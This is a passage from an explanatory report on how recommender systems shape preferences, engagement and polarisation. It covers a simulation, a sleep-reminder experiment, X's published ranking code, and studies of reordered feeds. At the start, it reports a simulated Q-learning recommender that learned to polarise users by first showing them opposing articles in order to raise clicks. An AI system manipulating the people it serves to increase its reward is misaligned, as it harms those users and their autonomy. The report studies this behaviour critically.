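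Kasirzadeh and Evans tested the idea on simulated users who each received 30 political articles from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources. A "strong left" user, for example, began with a 40% chance of clicking on a left-wing article and a 10% chance for the others. Drawing on research into polarization on social media, they assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more loyal to their own. The chance of a click could not rise above 75%.

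A rough calculation shows how tampering could increase clicks. Thirty left-wing articles would get 12 clicks from this user on average. If showing eight right-wing articles first were enough to raise the chance of a left-wing click to 75%, those eight would get only 0.8 clicks, but the 22 left-wing articles that followed would get 16.5, for a total of 17.3.

The system used Q-learning, which estimates the long-term value of each action in each state, and learned a strategy much like this. For left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the sequence identifying their politics, showed mostly right-wing articles in the second quarter, and then switched to left-wing ones. It did the reverse for right-wing users. It showed mainly centrist articles to centrists, whom the simulation did not allow it to polarize. The same pattern appeared with users whose starting preferences were not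 in the training data.

This shows that a learning system can discover manipulation when manipulation works, but in the simulation it worked by assumption. Preferences changed only in response to recommendations, and by a simple rule. In the experiments on a YouTube-like site described earlier, slanted recommendations hardly changed real people's political opinions, although tastes in entertainment may be easier to shift. Kasirzadeh and Evans also found that a simple strategy of trying sources at random and then keeping to the most successful one did about as well as tampering. They find this more concerning, because the system repeatedly learned to polarize people even though a safer strategy was nearly as good.

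One possible safeguard is to predict how a recommender will change viewers' preferences before it goes live. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) proposes learning from data how preferences respond to recommendations, then penalising a recommender that would move them too far from a "safe" path. Reference points for that path include the person's initial preferences and how those preferences would develop under random recommendations. In simulations, penalised systems kept preferences significantly closer to these reference points. But nobody can observe preferences directly, and people have good reasons to change their tastes, so deciding which changes are safe requires a value judgement.

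Both studies used simulations, so neither shows that a deployed system has learned to change what people want. Kuaishou's return-visit system has some of the features needed to do this, since it uses people's histories and receives rewards over many visits. But it can adjust only eight weights, and Cai and colleagues report how often people came back, not whether their tastes changed. To test whether the system changes tastes, Kuaishou could randomly assign some users to a version with no reward for later visits, and occasionally show both groups the same random selection of videos. If the groups' responses to those videos diverged over several months, the long-term reward would be changing people's tastes. Researchers would still have to establish whether that change increased the system's reward.

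The rewards in Kuaishou's papers count viewing, interactions and return visits. None includes mood, sleep, regret or survey answers, and the dislike button is the closest they come to measuring whether someone wanted a video. Including wellbeing would be technically possible, because the return-visit system already learns from a signal that can take days to arrive. It could also learn from viewers' answers the next morning about whether the previous evening's viewing was worthwhile. Kuaishou would have to predict most of those answers, as YouTube does with its ratings, and the system could also raise its score by lowering people's expectations of an evening.

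## A sleep reminder that increased late-night viewing

Kuaishou's published rewards don't include sleep, but a platform can also try to help people sleep by putting messages in the feed. In spring 2022, one of China's largest short-video platforms showed some users clips of celebrities telling them to go to bed. The group eligible for these clips spent more time on the app late at night, and the difference lasted at least eight weeks after the campaign. Researchers who analysed the experiment in 2026 did not name the platform, but they think the campaign gave the recommender system more information about what would keep people watching.

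### One extra clip between 1 and 5 a.m.

Twenty-eight celebrities, mostly actors and singers, recorded the reminders, which generally lasted under 30 seconds. The platform randomly assigned 10% of its users to a treatment group and the other 90% to a control group. When someone in the treatment group used the feed between 1 and 5 a.m., the ranking added a fixed bonus to the score of every reminder clip. The bonus made a reminder more likely to appear but did not guarantee it. Once one reminder had appeared in a person's feed, the bonus ended for that person. The platform did not disclose the size of the bonus.

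The campaign ran from 29 April to 6 May. The researchers drew 100,000 people from each group, all active on the first day, and followed them for eight more weeks. The two groups had used the app almost equally in the week before. During the campaign, 18.5% of the treatment group received a reminder, compared with 2.3% of the control group. People in the control group could still get one through the ordinary ranking. The table compares everyone in the two groups, including the large majority who never received a reminder.

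| Difference from the control group | Campaign week | 1 week later | 4 weeks later | 8 weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| App use between 1 and 5 a.m. | +13.8% | +6.9% | +5.0% | +3.6% |
| All app use | +2.1% | +0.9% | +0.9% | No significant change |

Daily records show slightly larger increases for the campaign, 14.75% in late-night use and 2.18% in total use. The platform's average user spends about 1.8 hours a day on the app, so 2.18% would be a little over two minutes a day. The evidence that late-night use stayed higher is strong. The rise in total use was of borderline statistical significance for six weeks and was not significant after that.

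The researchers also estimated that late-night use rose by 93% among people who saw a reminder because of the bonus. That percentage is misleadingly large because it compares the extra time with the average for all users, about a third of whom never opened the app between 1 and 5 a.m. during the campaign. People who saw a reminder were awake and scrolling, so their usual late-night use was probably well above average.

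Two checks suggest that the bonus caused the increase. Among people who never used the app in those hours during the campaign, there was no difference between the groups. The groups also did not differ in time spent on live broadcasts, which the bonus did not affect.

### Why a reminder might improve the feed

The researchers think the system had been showing some people less celebrity content than they would have watched. In their account, the campaign showed these people a celebrity, their responses revealed the unmet demand, and the system learned from those responses to choose more engaging videos, even after the bonus had ended. The researchers call this forced exploration, because the bonus made the system show videos that it would otherwise have ranked too low.

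A mathematical model explains why ordinary viewing might not correct the error. The system has an estimate, *m*, of the share of celebrity content that suits a group of viewers, and shows them that share. The share they would respond to best is θ. New evidence moves the estimate part of the way towards θ:

new estimate = *m* + *w* × (θ − *m*)

The weight *w* lies between 0 and 1 and is larger when the evidence is more informative. Changing the feed takes effort, such as retraining or engineering work, so the system changes it only if the expected gain outweighs that effort. If the estimate changes only slightly, the feed stays the same. The researchers call this range of small revisions the "inaction zone".

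In this invented example, celebrity clips make up 10% of the feed, but viewers would watch most if the share were 30%. In the simplest version of the model, the expected gain is the square of the change in the estimate. If acting requires an expected gain of more than 0.0025, the inaction zone covers revisions of up to 5 percentage points.

| | Ordinary viewing | Campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on the new evidence | 0.2 | 0.5 |
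| New estimate | 14% | 20% |
| Expected gain from changing the feed | 0.04² = 0.0016 | 0.10² = 0.0100 |
| Celebrity share of the feed afterwards | 10% | 20% |

The model allows only one round of learning. If the system kept its new estimate of 14%, a second round of ordinary viewing would raise it to about 17%, which is enough to change the feed. The campaign would then have made the feed change sooner, and the control group would gradually catch up. This would fit the results better than a permanent difference, because the effect on late-night use shrank by about three-quarters in eight weeks.

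### What changed in people's feeds

If the system learned from the campaign, the mix of videos should have stayed different after the bonus ended, and it did, slightly. The percentages in the last two columns are relative changes, so a 3.85% rise in games means they went from 3.92% of the feed to about 4.07%.

| Category | Share of the control group's feed | Change during the campaign | Change over the next eight weeks |
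|---|---|---|---|
| Games | 3.92% | +3.85% | +3.89% |
| Anime and comics | 3.19% | +2.19% | +2.45% |
| Celebrity entertainment | 2.03% | +1.46% | +0.58% |
| Cars | 2.33% | −1.47% | −1.79% |
| Books | 1.26% | −2.42% | −2.41% |

Across 38 categories, those that gained most tended to be the ones that had often appeared alongside celebrity entertainment in the feeds of that category's keenest viewers. The researchers take this as a sign that the system had updated its estimates of people's tastes. But the ranking also depends on the time of day. If the system tends to recommend games and anime late at night, people who stay up later will see more of them even if those estimates haven't changed.

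The conversion rate (the share of recommended videos that people played) rose in almost every category. For celebrity entertainment, it rose from 27.2% to about 27.5% during the campaign. The researchers think the system became better at choosing videos within each category, but the rate would also have risen if people had become more inclined to keep watching.

The third piece of evidence is the weakest. The researchers divided people into five groups by how much celebrity content they had been shown before the campaign. They expected the largest effect in the middle group, where the system had some, but not conclusive, evidence of interest. Celebrity content rose most in that group, by 1.71%, and hardly changed in the group that had seen the most, but none of these differences was statistically significant.

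It also seems unlikely that one boosted clip taught the system so much. The control group already saw about eight celebrity clips a day, so the system had plenty of evidence about their interest in such clips. In the eight weeks after the campaign, the treatment group got about one more celebrity clip every five or six days. The reminder may have been unusually informative because it appeared late at night, but the experiment did not test this.

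### Novelty, persuasion and habit

Novelty could explain why people paid attention to a reminder, but probably not why they used the app more two months later. Persuasion probably doesn't explain the lasting effect either, since one short message would have to influence people for weeks to do the opposite of what it advised. Some people may even have followed the advice. Among those who hadn't used the app late at night in the week before the campaign, late-night use was about 2% lower in the treatment group than in the control group, although this could be due to chance.

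The researchers found no clear sign that the clips also worked as advertisements for the celebrities. If they had, people should have become especially willing to watch celebrity videos and related subjects, but the rise in conversion rates was not significantly related to how close a category was to celebrity entertainment.

Habit is harder to rule out. Seeing a favourite actor at 1 a.m. could give someone a reason to stay up, and a few late nights could make the next one more likely. The researchers argue that habit would repeat people's existing viewing rather than change the mix of categories, but a habit of staying up would also change the mix if the feed is different at night. Such a habit would also explain why the effect faded slowly.

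### When the control group learns from the treatment group

Most recommender systems train on everyone's behaviour together, so a change tested on one group can also affect the group that didn't get it. *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms* (Brennan, Lin and colleagues, 2023) reports signs of this in a test that promoted recent videos in some countries but not in others. In countries without the promotion, people engaged more with recent videos if their viewing overlapped more with viewing in the countries that had it. This is a correlation, but it fits the idea that data from the countries with the promotion had changed recommendations in the others.

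In the sleep experiment, this kind of spillover would make the two groups more alike, so it would make the measured effect too small and can't explain why the treatment group watched more. The spillover was probably limited, because only a tenth of users were in the treatment group and the system relies heavily on each person's own history. Anything the system learned about viewers in general would have reached both groups, so the lasting difference could only have come from what it had stored about each person or from a change in the people themselves.

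Giving each group its own training data would prevent the spillover, but each system would have less data to learn from. Brennan and colleagues warn that this can bias the comparison in a new way, especially if the groups differ in size. *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing* (2025) describes complete separation as often infeasible.

### Experiments that change what the system learns

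A YouTube experiment gives clearer evidence that temporarily changing someone's viewing history can have lasting effects. In *Nudging recommendation algorithms increases news consumption and diversity on YouTube*, Yu, Haroon and colleagues (2024) recruited 2,142 frequent users and analysed data from 1,188 of them. After a week of normal use, a browser extension played a news video in the background every ten minutes for some participants. Others saw a banner about the benefits of news, and a control group saw no change. Both treatments lasted two weeks.

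The background videos raised the share of news in recommendations from 7.9% to 16.4%, and participants watched about one more news video per active day than the control group. In the week after the extension stopped playing videos, news made up 19.0% of their recommendations, and they still watched a quarter of a video more per day. The banner had no detectable effect on viewing. Yu and colleagues also estimated how recommendations and viewing affect each other. A 1% rise in news recommendations increased the share of news people watched by 0.16%, while a 1% rise in news watching increased later news recommendations by only 0.02%.

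This experiment gave the system false evidence that people were interested in news, so the first change in recommendations did not depend on whether they liked news. The results show that altering a viewing history can change both the feed and what people watch, but they don't show that a single reminder clip is enough.

Facebook ran a four-week test on Watch, its video service, that measured the downside of showing unfamiliar videos separately from the benefit of learning from the responses. Mahajan, Qu and colleagues (2023), in *PIE*, describe four groups of users. Some had about 6% of their feed filled with videos from creators new to them, and some got recommendations from a model trained on responses to such videos.

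| Compared with neither change | Effect on engagement |
|---|---|
| New creators shown, model not trained on the responses | −0.53% |
| No new creators shown, model trained on the responses | +0.28% |
| Both | No significant change |

Learning from exploration therefore increased engagement only slightly. In the sleep experiment, total use was still about 0.9% higher in most weeks after the campaign, although each person had received at most one boosted clip. The two tests measured different things, and the system may learn more from a person's own response than from other people's. Even so, the contrast is a reason to doubt that the recommender's learning explains the whole effect.

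### Testing a wellbeing feature after retraining

A reminder inside a feed is also a video that the system can learn from, unlike a pop-up, which interrupts the feed without competing for a place in it. A team that checked only whether people closed the app after a reminder would miss any later change in their recommendations. The test needs to continue after the recommender has retrained, with a control group that is never eligible for the reminder.

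A one-week test of the reminder could have shown that late-night use had risen, but not that the increase would last. With another feature, use might fall on the first night and rise after retraining. Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, show the value of measuring results after a boost has ended. On a Google short-video platform, they reserved places for new and rarely seen videos, then counted positive responses only after each video had lost its reserved place. They divided both users and videos between the test and control groups, so that a video promoted in one group could not become popular in the other. Over three months, about 50% more videos in the test group reached each of the high thresholds, which ranged from 10,000 to 10 million positive responses.

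A further trial could test the explanation for the sleep result with three groups. The first would get no reminders, and the second would get them as before. The third would also get reminders, but the recommender would learn nothing from each person's response or from the rest of that night's viewing. If late-night use rose only in the second group, the recommender's learning would be the likely cause. If it rose equally in the second and third groups, the cause would be the viewers' own behaviour.

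The researchers suggest that platforms could use similar campaigns to learn what people would watch if the system offered it. They acknowledge that this conflicts with the purpose of a sleep reminder. A company could publicise such a campaign as a wellbeing measure while benefiting from the extra viewing.

The experiment did not measure sleep, mood or whether people were glad they had stayed on the app. Some of the extra late-night use may have replaced time on other apps rather than sleep. The University of Washington's Foster School of Business describes another study in which people who took up TikTok slept less, while heavy use of Netflix had no measurable effect on sleep.

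Lost sleep would have been hard to detect by adding a survey to the reminder experiment, because the bonus increased the share of people who saw a reminder by only 16 percentage points. If those additional people slept ten minutes less, the treatment group's average would fall by less than two minutes. A survey would be more likely to detect the loss if it covered only people in both groups who opened the app after 1 a.m. and asked them the next day when they had fallen asleep.

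## X: published ranking code and tests against a chronological feed

Researchers who analysed the sleep reminder never learned how large its ranking bonus was. X, called Twitter until July 2023, has published far more about how it ranks posts. Its main feed, "For You", mixes posts from followed accounts with posts from strangers. In 2023 users could switch to a chronological feed, so researchers could compare the two without the company's help.

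Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022, promised on 10 January 2026 to publish the ranking code within a week and again every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). The code appeared on 20 January. The first major update came on 15 May, and another followed on 13 August.

### Two sources of posts and one model to rank them

xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026), the guide published with the code by Musk's AI company, describes two sources of candidates. The first, Thunder, keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the person follows. In the January version it went back 48 hours, according to codepointer's *[x-algorithm] How X Decides What 550 Million Users See*. The second, Phoenix, searches the whole platform for posts that match the person's interests. It is a two-tower model like the one on Instagram's Explore page, but it computes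 the user's embedding with a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. The transformer's main input is the sequence of posts that the person has liked, replied to, shared or otherwise responded to.

Filters then remove duplicates, old posts, posts the person has already seen, and anything from blocked accounts or with muted words. After ranking, a second round of filters removes spam and violent material and keeps only the highest-scoring post from each conversation. In this round, X applies a stricter standard to posts from accounts the person doesn't follow.

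Phoenix also does the ranking, with a transformer adapted from xAI's language model Grok. For each candidate, it predicts the probability of many responses:

- **Public responses:** liking, replying, reposting, quoting, sharing, and following the author.
- **Signs of interest:** clicking on the post or the author's profile, enlarging a photo, watching a video, and pausing on the post.
- **Signs of displeasure:** pressing "not interested", and blocking, muting or reporting.

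The January code also predicted how long the person would spend on the post. By May the formula combined 22 predictions, according to the newsletter Machine Learning At Scale. It is the usual weighted sum, with negative weights for the signs of displeasure.

Because the predictions are personal, these penalties can keep a provocative post out of one person's feed but not another's. If a reply has a weight of 10 and a block −50, an angry post scores 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7 for someone who likes to argue and has an 8% chance of replying and a 0.2% chance of blocking the author. For someone with a 1% chance of replying and a 2% chance of blocking, the same post scores 0.1 − 1.0 = −0.9. The model also can't distinguish quoting a post to endorse it from quoting it to attack it, as codepointer points out.

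xAI says the new system has no "hand-engineered" features, meaning facts about posts and people that engineers chose as inputs. The older system had hundreds. But engineers still set the weights, and they wrote several rules that change the scores afterwards.

### Why each post gets its score alone

The transformer scores many candidate posts at once to save time. Normally, each part of a transformer's input can affect how it processes the rest, so a post's score could depend on which other posts were in the same batch. X's engineers prevent this by letting each post's score draw on the person's history and the post itself, but not on the other candidates. A post therefore gets the same score in any batch, and the system can store and reuse it.

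This is a strict form of pointwise scoring, so the model can't account for how similar the posts are to one another. Kuaishou tried to avoid this drawback by generating a whole session together.

Any variety has to come from later steps. The May code includes an experimental reranker that uses a determinantal point process, a method for choosing items that score well but differ from one another. The production ranker in the same code still uses the weighted sum.

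### Repeated authors and accounts the person doesn't follow

The main rule for variety limits how often one author appears. The system sorts the candidates by score and multiplies each author's posts by:

multiplier = (1 − floor) × decay<sup>n</sup> + floor

Here *n* is the number of higher-scoring posts by the same author. An author's highest-scoring post has *n* = 0, so it keeps its full score. The decay, a number below 1, determines how quickly the multiplier falls, and the floor is its lower limit. With a decay of 0.5 and a floor of 0.3, the multipliers are 1, 0.65, 0.475 and so on towards 0.3.

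The system then multiplies the scores of posts from accounts the person doesn't follow by another number, usually below 1. In this invented example, the number is 0.7, and the person follows Ana and Ben but not Chloe.

| Post | Original score | Repeated-author multiplier | Not-followed multiplier | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's first | 1.00 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Ana's second | 0.95 | 0.65 | 1 | 0.62 |
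| Chloe's | 0.92 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Ana's third | 0.90 | 0.475 | 1 | 0.43 |
| Ben's | 0.70 | 1 | 1 | 0.70 |

Ben's post moves from last place to second, although the model predicts the weakest response to it. The rule depends only on who wrote each post, so five posts on one subject by five different authors would keep their full scores.

Multiplying a negative score by a number below 1 would raise it instead of lowering it, for example from −1 to −0.7. The code therefore first shifts all the scores so that none is below zero, as shown in Mintlify's *Scoring and ranking*.

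### The weights in 2023 and 2026

Twitter first published its weights in 2023, for the older system. According to *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026), a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A reply that the post's author responded to had a weight of 75, and a report had a weight of about −369, according to helloai's *X just open sourced its algorithm*. With those weights, a 0.1% chance of a report almost cancelled out a 0.5% chance of a reply that the author would answer.

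Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist who analysed the 2023 release for the Knight First Amendment Institute, said it was the first time a major social media platform had published its engagement formula. He approved of the heavy penalty for negative feedback because it let people improve their feeds by marking what they didn't want. He was also glad that the formula apparently didn't reward pausing on a post while scrolling, because he thought such a reward would promote posts that people can't help staring at. The 2026 code does predict whether a person will pause on a post, and how long they will spend on it.

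X left the weights out of its January 2026 release "for security reasons", Engadget reports in *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*. X published them in August. Copying a link to a post now counts 40 times as much as a like, according to the Russian news report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). The August release also shows a bonus for new authors.

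An action with a large weight may still have little effect on the ranking if it is rare. If someone has a 4% chance of liking a post and a 0.1% chance of copying its link, the two actions add the same amount to the post's score. Doubling a post's score also doesn't double its audience. Narayanan made this point about the 2023 code, which multiplied the scores of paying subscribers' posts by two to four. The effect on the posts' reach depended on the post, the reader and how people responded.

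### What X has not published

The January release had no information about the training data. In May, X added a small pre-trained model that anyone can run, with two layers and embeddings of 256 numbers, but it did not add the production model. Roberg reports in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile* that the main code wouldn't compile because it relied on missing files, including the one with the weights.

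Even after the August release, the production model's learned parameters remain private. According to *What's missing*, an anonymous guide to the code, the release also leaves out the advertising auction, the method for building each person's history and some of the instructions for the system that classifies posts. X replaced several thresholds for the severity of violations with the placeholder 9.99.

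The most important thing missing from the published code is the model that makes the predictions. Without it, outsiders can calculate a score from a set of predictions, but they can't find out what the system would predict for a real person. Narayanan considers training data much more important than code, because two different algorithms trained on the same data will usually behave more alike than one algorithm trained on two sets of data. X can also change the weights at any time, and Twitter had already updated the 2023 weights once by the time Narayanan described them. To learn how the feed affects people, researchers have to study its users.

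### What the ranking showed people, and what they wanted

In February 2023, Milli and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts that Twitter's ranking would have shown each of 806 American users. They also collected the ten newest posts from accounts each person followed. Participants then rated all the posts in random order. They could take part up to four times, which produced 1,730 pairs of feeds. The table shows, in standard deviations, how the ranked posts differed from the chronological ones.

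| Measure | All posts | Political posts |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Wanted to see posts like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

Anger was expressed in 62% of the ranked political posts and 52% of the chronological ones. Hostility towards the other political side appeared in 46% of the ranked posts and 38% of the chronological ones. The ranked posts made readers feel 0.17 standard deviations worse about the other side and slightly better about their own.

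Readers felt 0.12 SD happier after the ranked posts, but also 0.12 SD more anxious and slightly sadder. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked posts to make people happier and less angry, anxious or sad, because a platform that wants people to return has a reason to please them.

Twitter's own tests had found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Yet participants only slightly preferred the posts it chose, and for political posts they preferred the chronological feed. Engagement therefore predicted people's stated preferences poorly, especially in politics.

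The ranking did not isolate readers from opposing views. Posts from the other political side made up 16% of political posts in the ranked feed and 11% in the chronological one, while the share from readers' own side hardly differed.

Milli and colleagues also tested ranking by stated preference. They selected the ten posts each person most wanted to see from the roughly 20 that person had rated. Compared with Twitter's ranking, these posts contained less anger and partisanship and made readers happier. But most of the improvement came from removing posts by the other side and posts that attacked the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile posts sharply reduced hostility without narrowing the range of views.

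This is an optimistic test because the researchers selected posts using each person's actual answers, which a platform would have to predict, as YouTube does with its star ratings. But X could choose from millions of posts, including civil ones from the other side, while the researchers had only 20 per person, about half of them picked by the engagement ranking.

Like YouTube's ratings, these answers are about single posts rather than a whole session. Rating 20 posts in a survey is also slower and more deliberate than reading a feed. The participants were younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in general.

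A later audit suggests why engagement and preference diverge. Epstein and colleagues collected feeds from 715 American X users in September and October 2024, and used a language model to identify the values each post expressed, such as tradition, caring or achievement. They compared these with the values participants said were important to them. The table shows the correlations.

| | Democrats | Republicans |
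|---|---|---|
| Values the ranking amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Values in posts people liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Values in posts people replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

Posts from accounts people followed generally matched their values, with a correlation of 0.30. But among those posts, the ones the ranking promoted tended to express other values, particularly for Democrats. A second study found the same gap between the parties, although its correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

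Epstein and colleagues think replies may be the cause. People mostly like posts they agree with, but they also reply to argue. Replies were only 6.8% of the responses in the study. If X still counted a reply as 27 likes, as it did in 2023, and every other response counted as one like, replies would make up about two-thirds of the weighted total. A person who argued with a post could then get more posts to argue with. This explanation fits the data, but the study did not test it by experiment, and the figures for individual responses come from only 149 people.

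### Turning the ranking on and off

Neither audit changed anyone's feed for long enough to affect their views or wellbeing. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues ran a longer experiment in the summer of 2023. They randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed and paid them to keep to it for about seven weeks. Before the assignment, 76% used the ranked feed, which was the default, and 24% had chosen the chronological one. About 85% said they kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

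The study amounts to two experiments. One measures the effect of turning the ranking on for the 1,206 people who had used the chronological feed, some of whom switched to the ranked feed. The other measures the effect of turning it off for the remaining 3,759, some of whom switched to the chronological feed.

| Outcome | Turning the ranking on | Turning it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.140 SD | −0.055 SD (not significant) |
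| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.124 SD | +0.017 SD (not significant) |
| Partisanship and affective polarization | −0.004 SD (not significant) | +0.002 SD (not significant) |
| Low wellbeing | +0.033 SD (not significant) | +0.010 SD (not significant) |

People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to prioritise issues such as inflation, immigration and crime, which Republicans considered important. Of those who switched, 40.9% had a negative view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, compared with 33.4% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, since Democrats' views hardly moved, but the sample was too small to be sure.

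Sample size is unlikely to explain the difference between the two experiments. The second had three times as many participants, enough to detect a reversal of the 0.124 SD shift.

The wellbeing results are less conclusive. A rough calculation from the published figures suggests that turning the ranking on could have done anything from improving wellbeing by 0.04 SD to reducing it by 0.10 SD. The experiment could therefore have missed a harm larger than the 0.060 SD that people gained by leaving Facebook. The estimate for turning the ranking off is more precise, and makes a benefit of more than about 0.03 SD unlikely. Participants were about 50 years old on average, so neither estimate is much evidence about teenagers.

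The lack of an effect on affective polarization does not necessarily conflict with the Milli audit, in which ranked posts made readers feel worse about the other side. Readers in that audit reported their feelings immediately after each post, and such reactions may fade or make little difference to someone who has disliked the other party for years. The University of St.Gallen's *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* similarly suggests that opinions on current issues shift more quickly than political identities do.

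### Why turning the ranking off did not reverse its effects

Gauthier and colleagues had several hundred participants run a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each feed. The ranked feed had a larger share of conservative posts than the chronological feed (17.1% against 14.6%) and of posts from political activists (27.3% against 21.5%), but a smaller share from news organisations (11.3% against 26.7%).

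The ranking also influenced which accounts people followed. Among participants who began with the chronological feed and shared their usernames, 11.7% of those who switched to the ranked feed followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who didn't switch. Turning the ranking off had no such effect, because people kept following the accounts they already had.

This could explain the asymmetry. Someone who switches from a chronological feed to the ranked one may discover activists and follow them. If that person later switches back, the chronological feed will still show everything those activists post. To check this, Gauthier and colleagues examined the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the ranked one. The share of posts from conservative accounts was 9 percentage points higher in those feeds than in the feeds of people who had never switched.

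Most participants who turned the ranking off had used it before, so it may already have influenced whom they followed. The same could be true of the 2020 trials on Facebook and Instagram, which only turned the ranking off. A chronological feed is therefore not a neutral baseline, since it shows posts from accounts that people may have followed because of the ranking.

The explanation is plausible but not certain. People who had chosen a chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more interested in news than the others. Adjusting for such differences did not change the results, but they may also have differed in ways the survey didn't measure, such as how much they like to control what they see. The comparison of followed accounts covered only 556 people who had started with the chronological feed.

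In a stronger test, researchers would recruit people as they opened their first X account and randomly assign them to the ranked or the chronological feed. No earlier ranking would then have influenced which accounts they followed. The researchers could switch half of each group to the other feed after six months, and measure mood and life satisfaction throughout.

Such a trial would also provide evidence about the current system. Milli and colleagues and Gauthier and colleagues studied the feed in 2023, and Epstein and colleagues studied it in 2024, all before X published the Phoenix code. The new ranking still rewards predicted engagement, so it may still favour posts that provoke people. But X has changed the model and the weights, so the effects measured in 2023 may now differ in size.

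## Feeds reordered by researchers to reduce hostility

Gauthier and colleagues could compare only the two feeds that X already offered. To test a less hostile feed, researchers have to build it and show it to real users. Four experiments that began around the 2024 US election campaign did this without the platforms' help. Two made people slightly less hostile to the other political party, one made Bluesky, a smaller rival to X, more enjoyable, and one left people more anxious and depressed.

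### Changing a feed from outside

When someone opens X or Facebook on a computer, the browser requests a batch of posts from the platform. A browser extension, a small program that the user installs, can intercept the batch and send the text to the researchers' server. The server reorders the posts, and can also remove or add some, before the person sees them. Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* that this has to happen quickly. Their server returned every batch after half a second, including the control group's unchanged batches, so that any difference between the groups could not be due to a slower feed.

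Bluesky publishes every public post in a live stream and lets anyone build a feed that users can choose as their default, so researchers can reorder feeds there without a browser extension. In *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, Brady, Doyle and colleagues (2026) could therefore control which posts were retrieved as well as how they were ranked. An extension mostly has to work with posts that the platform has already selected.

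Extensions also miss most social media use, which takes place on phones. Participants in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge averaged only about 8.5 minutes a day on Facebook, X and Reddit in the browser where the researchers could alter their feeds. People who use these sites on a computer and agree to install an extension are unusual. Stray and colleagues contacted over 250,000 people and spent more than $400,000 on recruitment to get a sample of 9,386.

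### Turning partisan hostility up and down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) studied 1,256 Democrats and Republicans who used X in the summer of 2024. Participants had their normal feed for three days, and the researchers changed some people's feeds for the next seven.

A language model checked each political post for eight features, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. Posts with at least four of these features counted as hostile and made up about 11% of the normal feed. One experiment, with 727 people, moved hostile posts far down the feed, which reduced exposure to them by 91%. The other, with 529 people, inserted extra hostile posts from other participants' feeds, which increased exposure by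 23%. Each experiment had its own control group.

The researchers asked about feelings in short surveys within the feed and again after the experiment. All scales in this table run from 0 to 100.

| Difference from the control group | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Warmth towards the other party, in the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Warmth towards the other party, afterwards | +2.11 | −2.48 |
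| Anger, in the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, in the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

The effects on warmth afterwards were statistically significant, but the estimates were imprecise. Showing fewer hostile posts, for example, could plausibly have increased warmth by anywhere from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Neither change affected how calm or excited people felt.

The effects on anger and sadness seem to have been brief. When the final survey asked how often people had felt these emotions while reading social media over the past week, neither experiment showed a significant difference. The surveys in the feed appeared at or near where a hostile post was, or would have been, so they were more likely to capture an immediate reaction.

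Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in visits to X, time spent there, posting, liking or sharing, but the study could have missed fairly large changes. People shown fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of the posts they saw, compared with 4.96% in the control group, and this relative difference of about a sixth was not significant. The researchers had also told everyone to use X daily, so the results are weak evidence of whether people would normally visit less.

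### Five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a larger and longer experiment. Stray and colleagues invited other researchers to propose rankings, chose three with the help of expert judges, and added two of their own. From September 2024 to February 2025, a browser extension either applied one of the five rankings to participants' feeds or left the platform's ranking in place.

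Several of the designs drew on bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people on opposing sides are both likely to value. The five rankings worked as follows:

- **Uprank Bridging** moved up posts and comments whose wording showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity or reasoning.
- **Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic** did the same, but also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and expressions of moral outrage.
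- **Diverse Approval** replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both Republicans and Democrats to find valuable, interesting and engaging.
- **Challenging Stereotypes** replaced the most political fifth of the feed, mainly with posts that contradict assumptions about the parties, such as a prominent conservative supporting a Democrat.
- **Add News** inserted stories from 95 reliable outlets with varied political leanings, matched to subjects already in the person's feed. These made up at most 15% of a day's posts.

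The first two used Perspective, a tool from Google's Jigsaw unit that estimates how readers would describe a text. On average, they moved each post by about 30% of the list's length, or 15 places in a list of 50.

Diverse Approval shows most clearly how bridging differs from ranking by overall popularity. The language model estimated each post's appeal to the average Republican and the average Democrat on a scale from 1 to 5, and the lower estimate became its score. A hypothetical attack on a Republican senator might get 5 for Democrats and 1 for Republicans, while a report on flood repairs might get 3 for both. Both posts average 3, but the attack scores 1 and the report scores 3. Only the report would qualify, because posts needed a score of at least 3. X's Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts, uses the same basic idea with ratings from real users. Stray and colleagues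 did not systematically check whether their model's estimates matched what real Republicans and Democrats thought.

The table shows the results in standard deviations, and asterisks mark those that were statistically significant. A negative number means improvement for polarization but worsening for the other two measures.

| Ranking | Affective polarization | Experience of the platforms | Wellbeing |
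|---|---|---|---|
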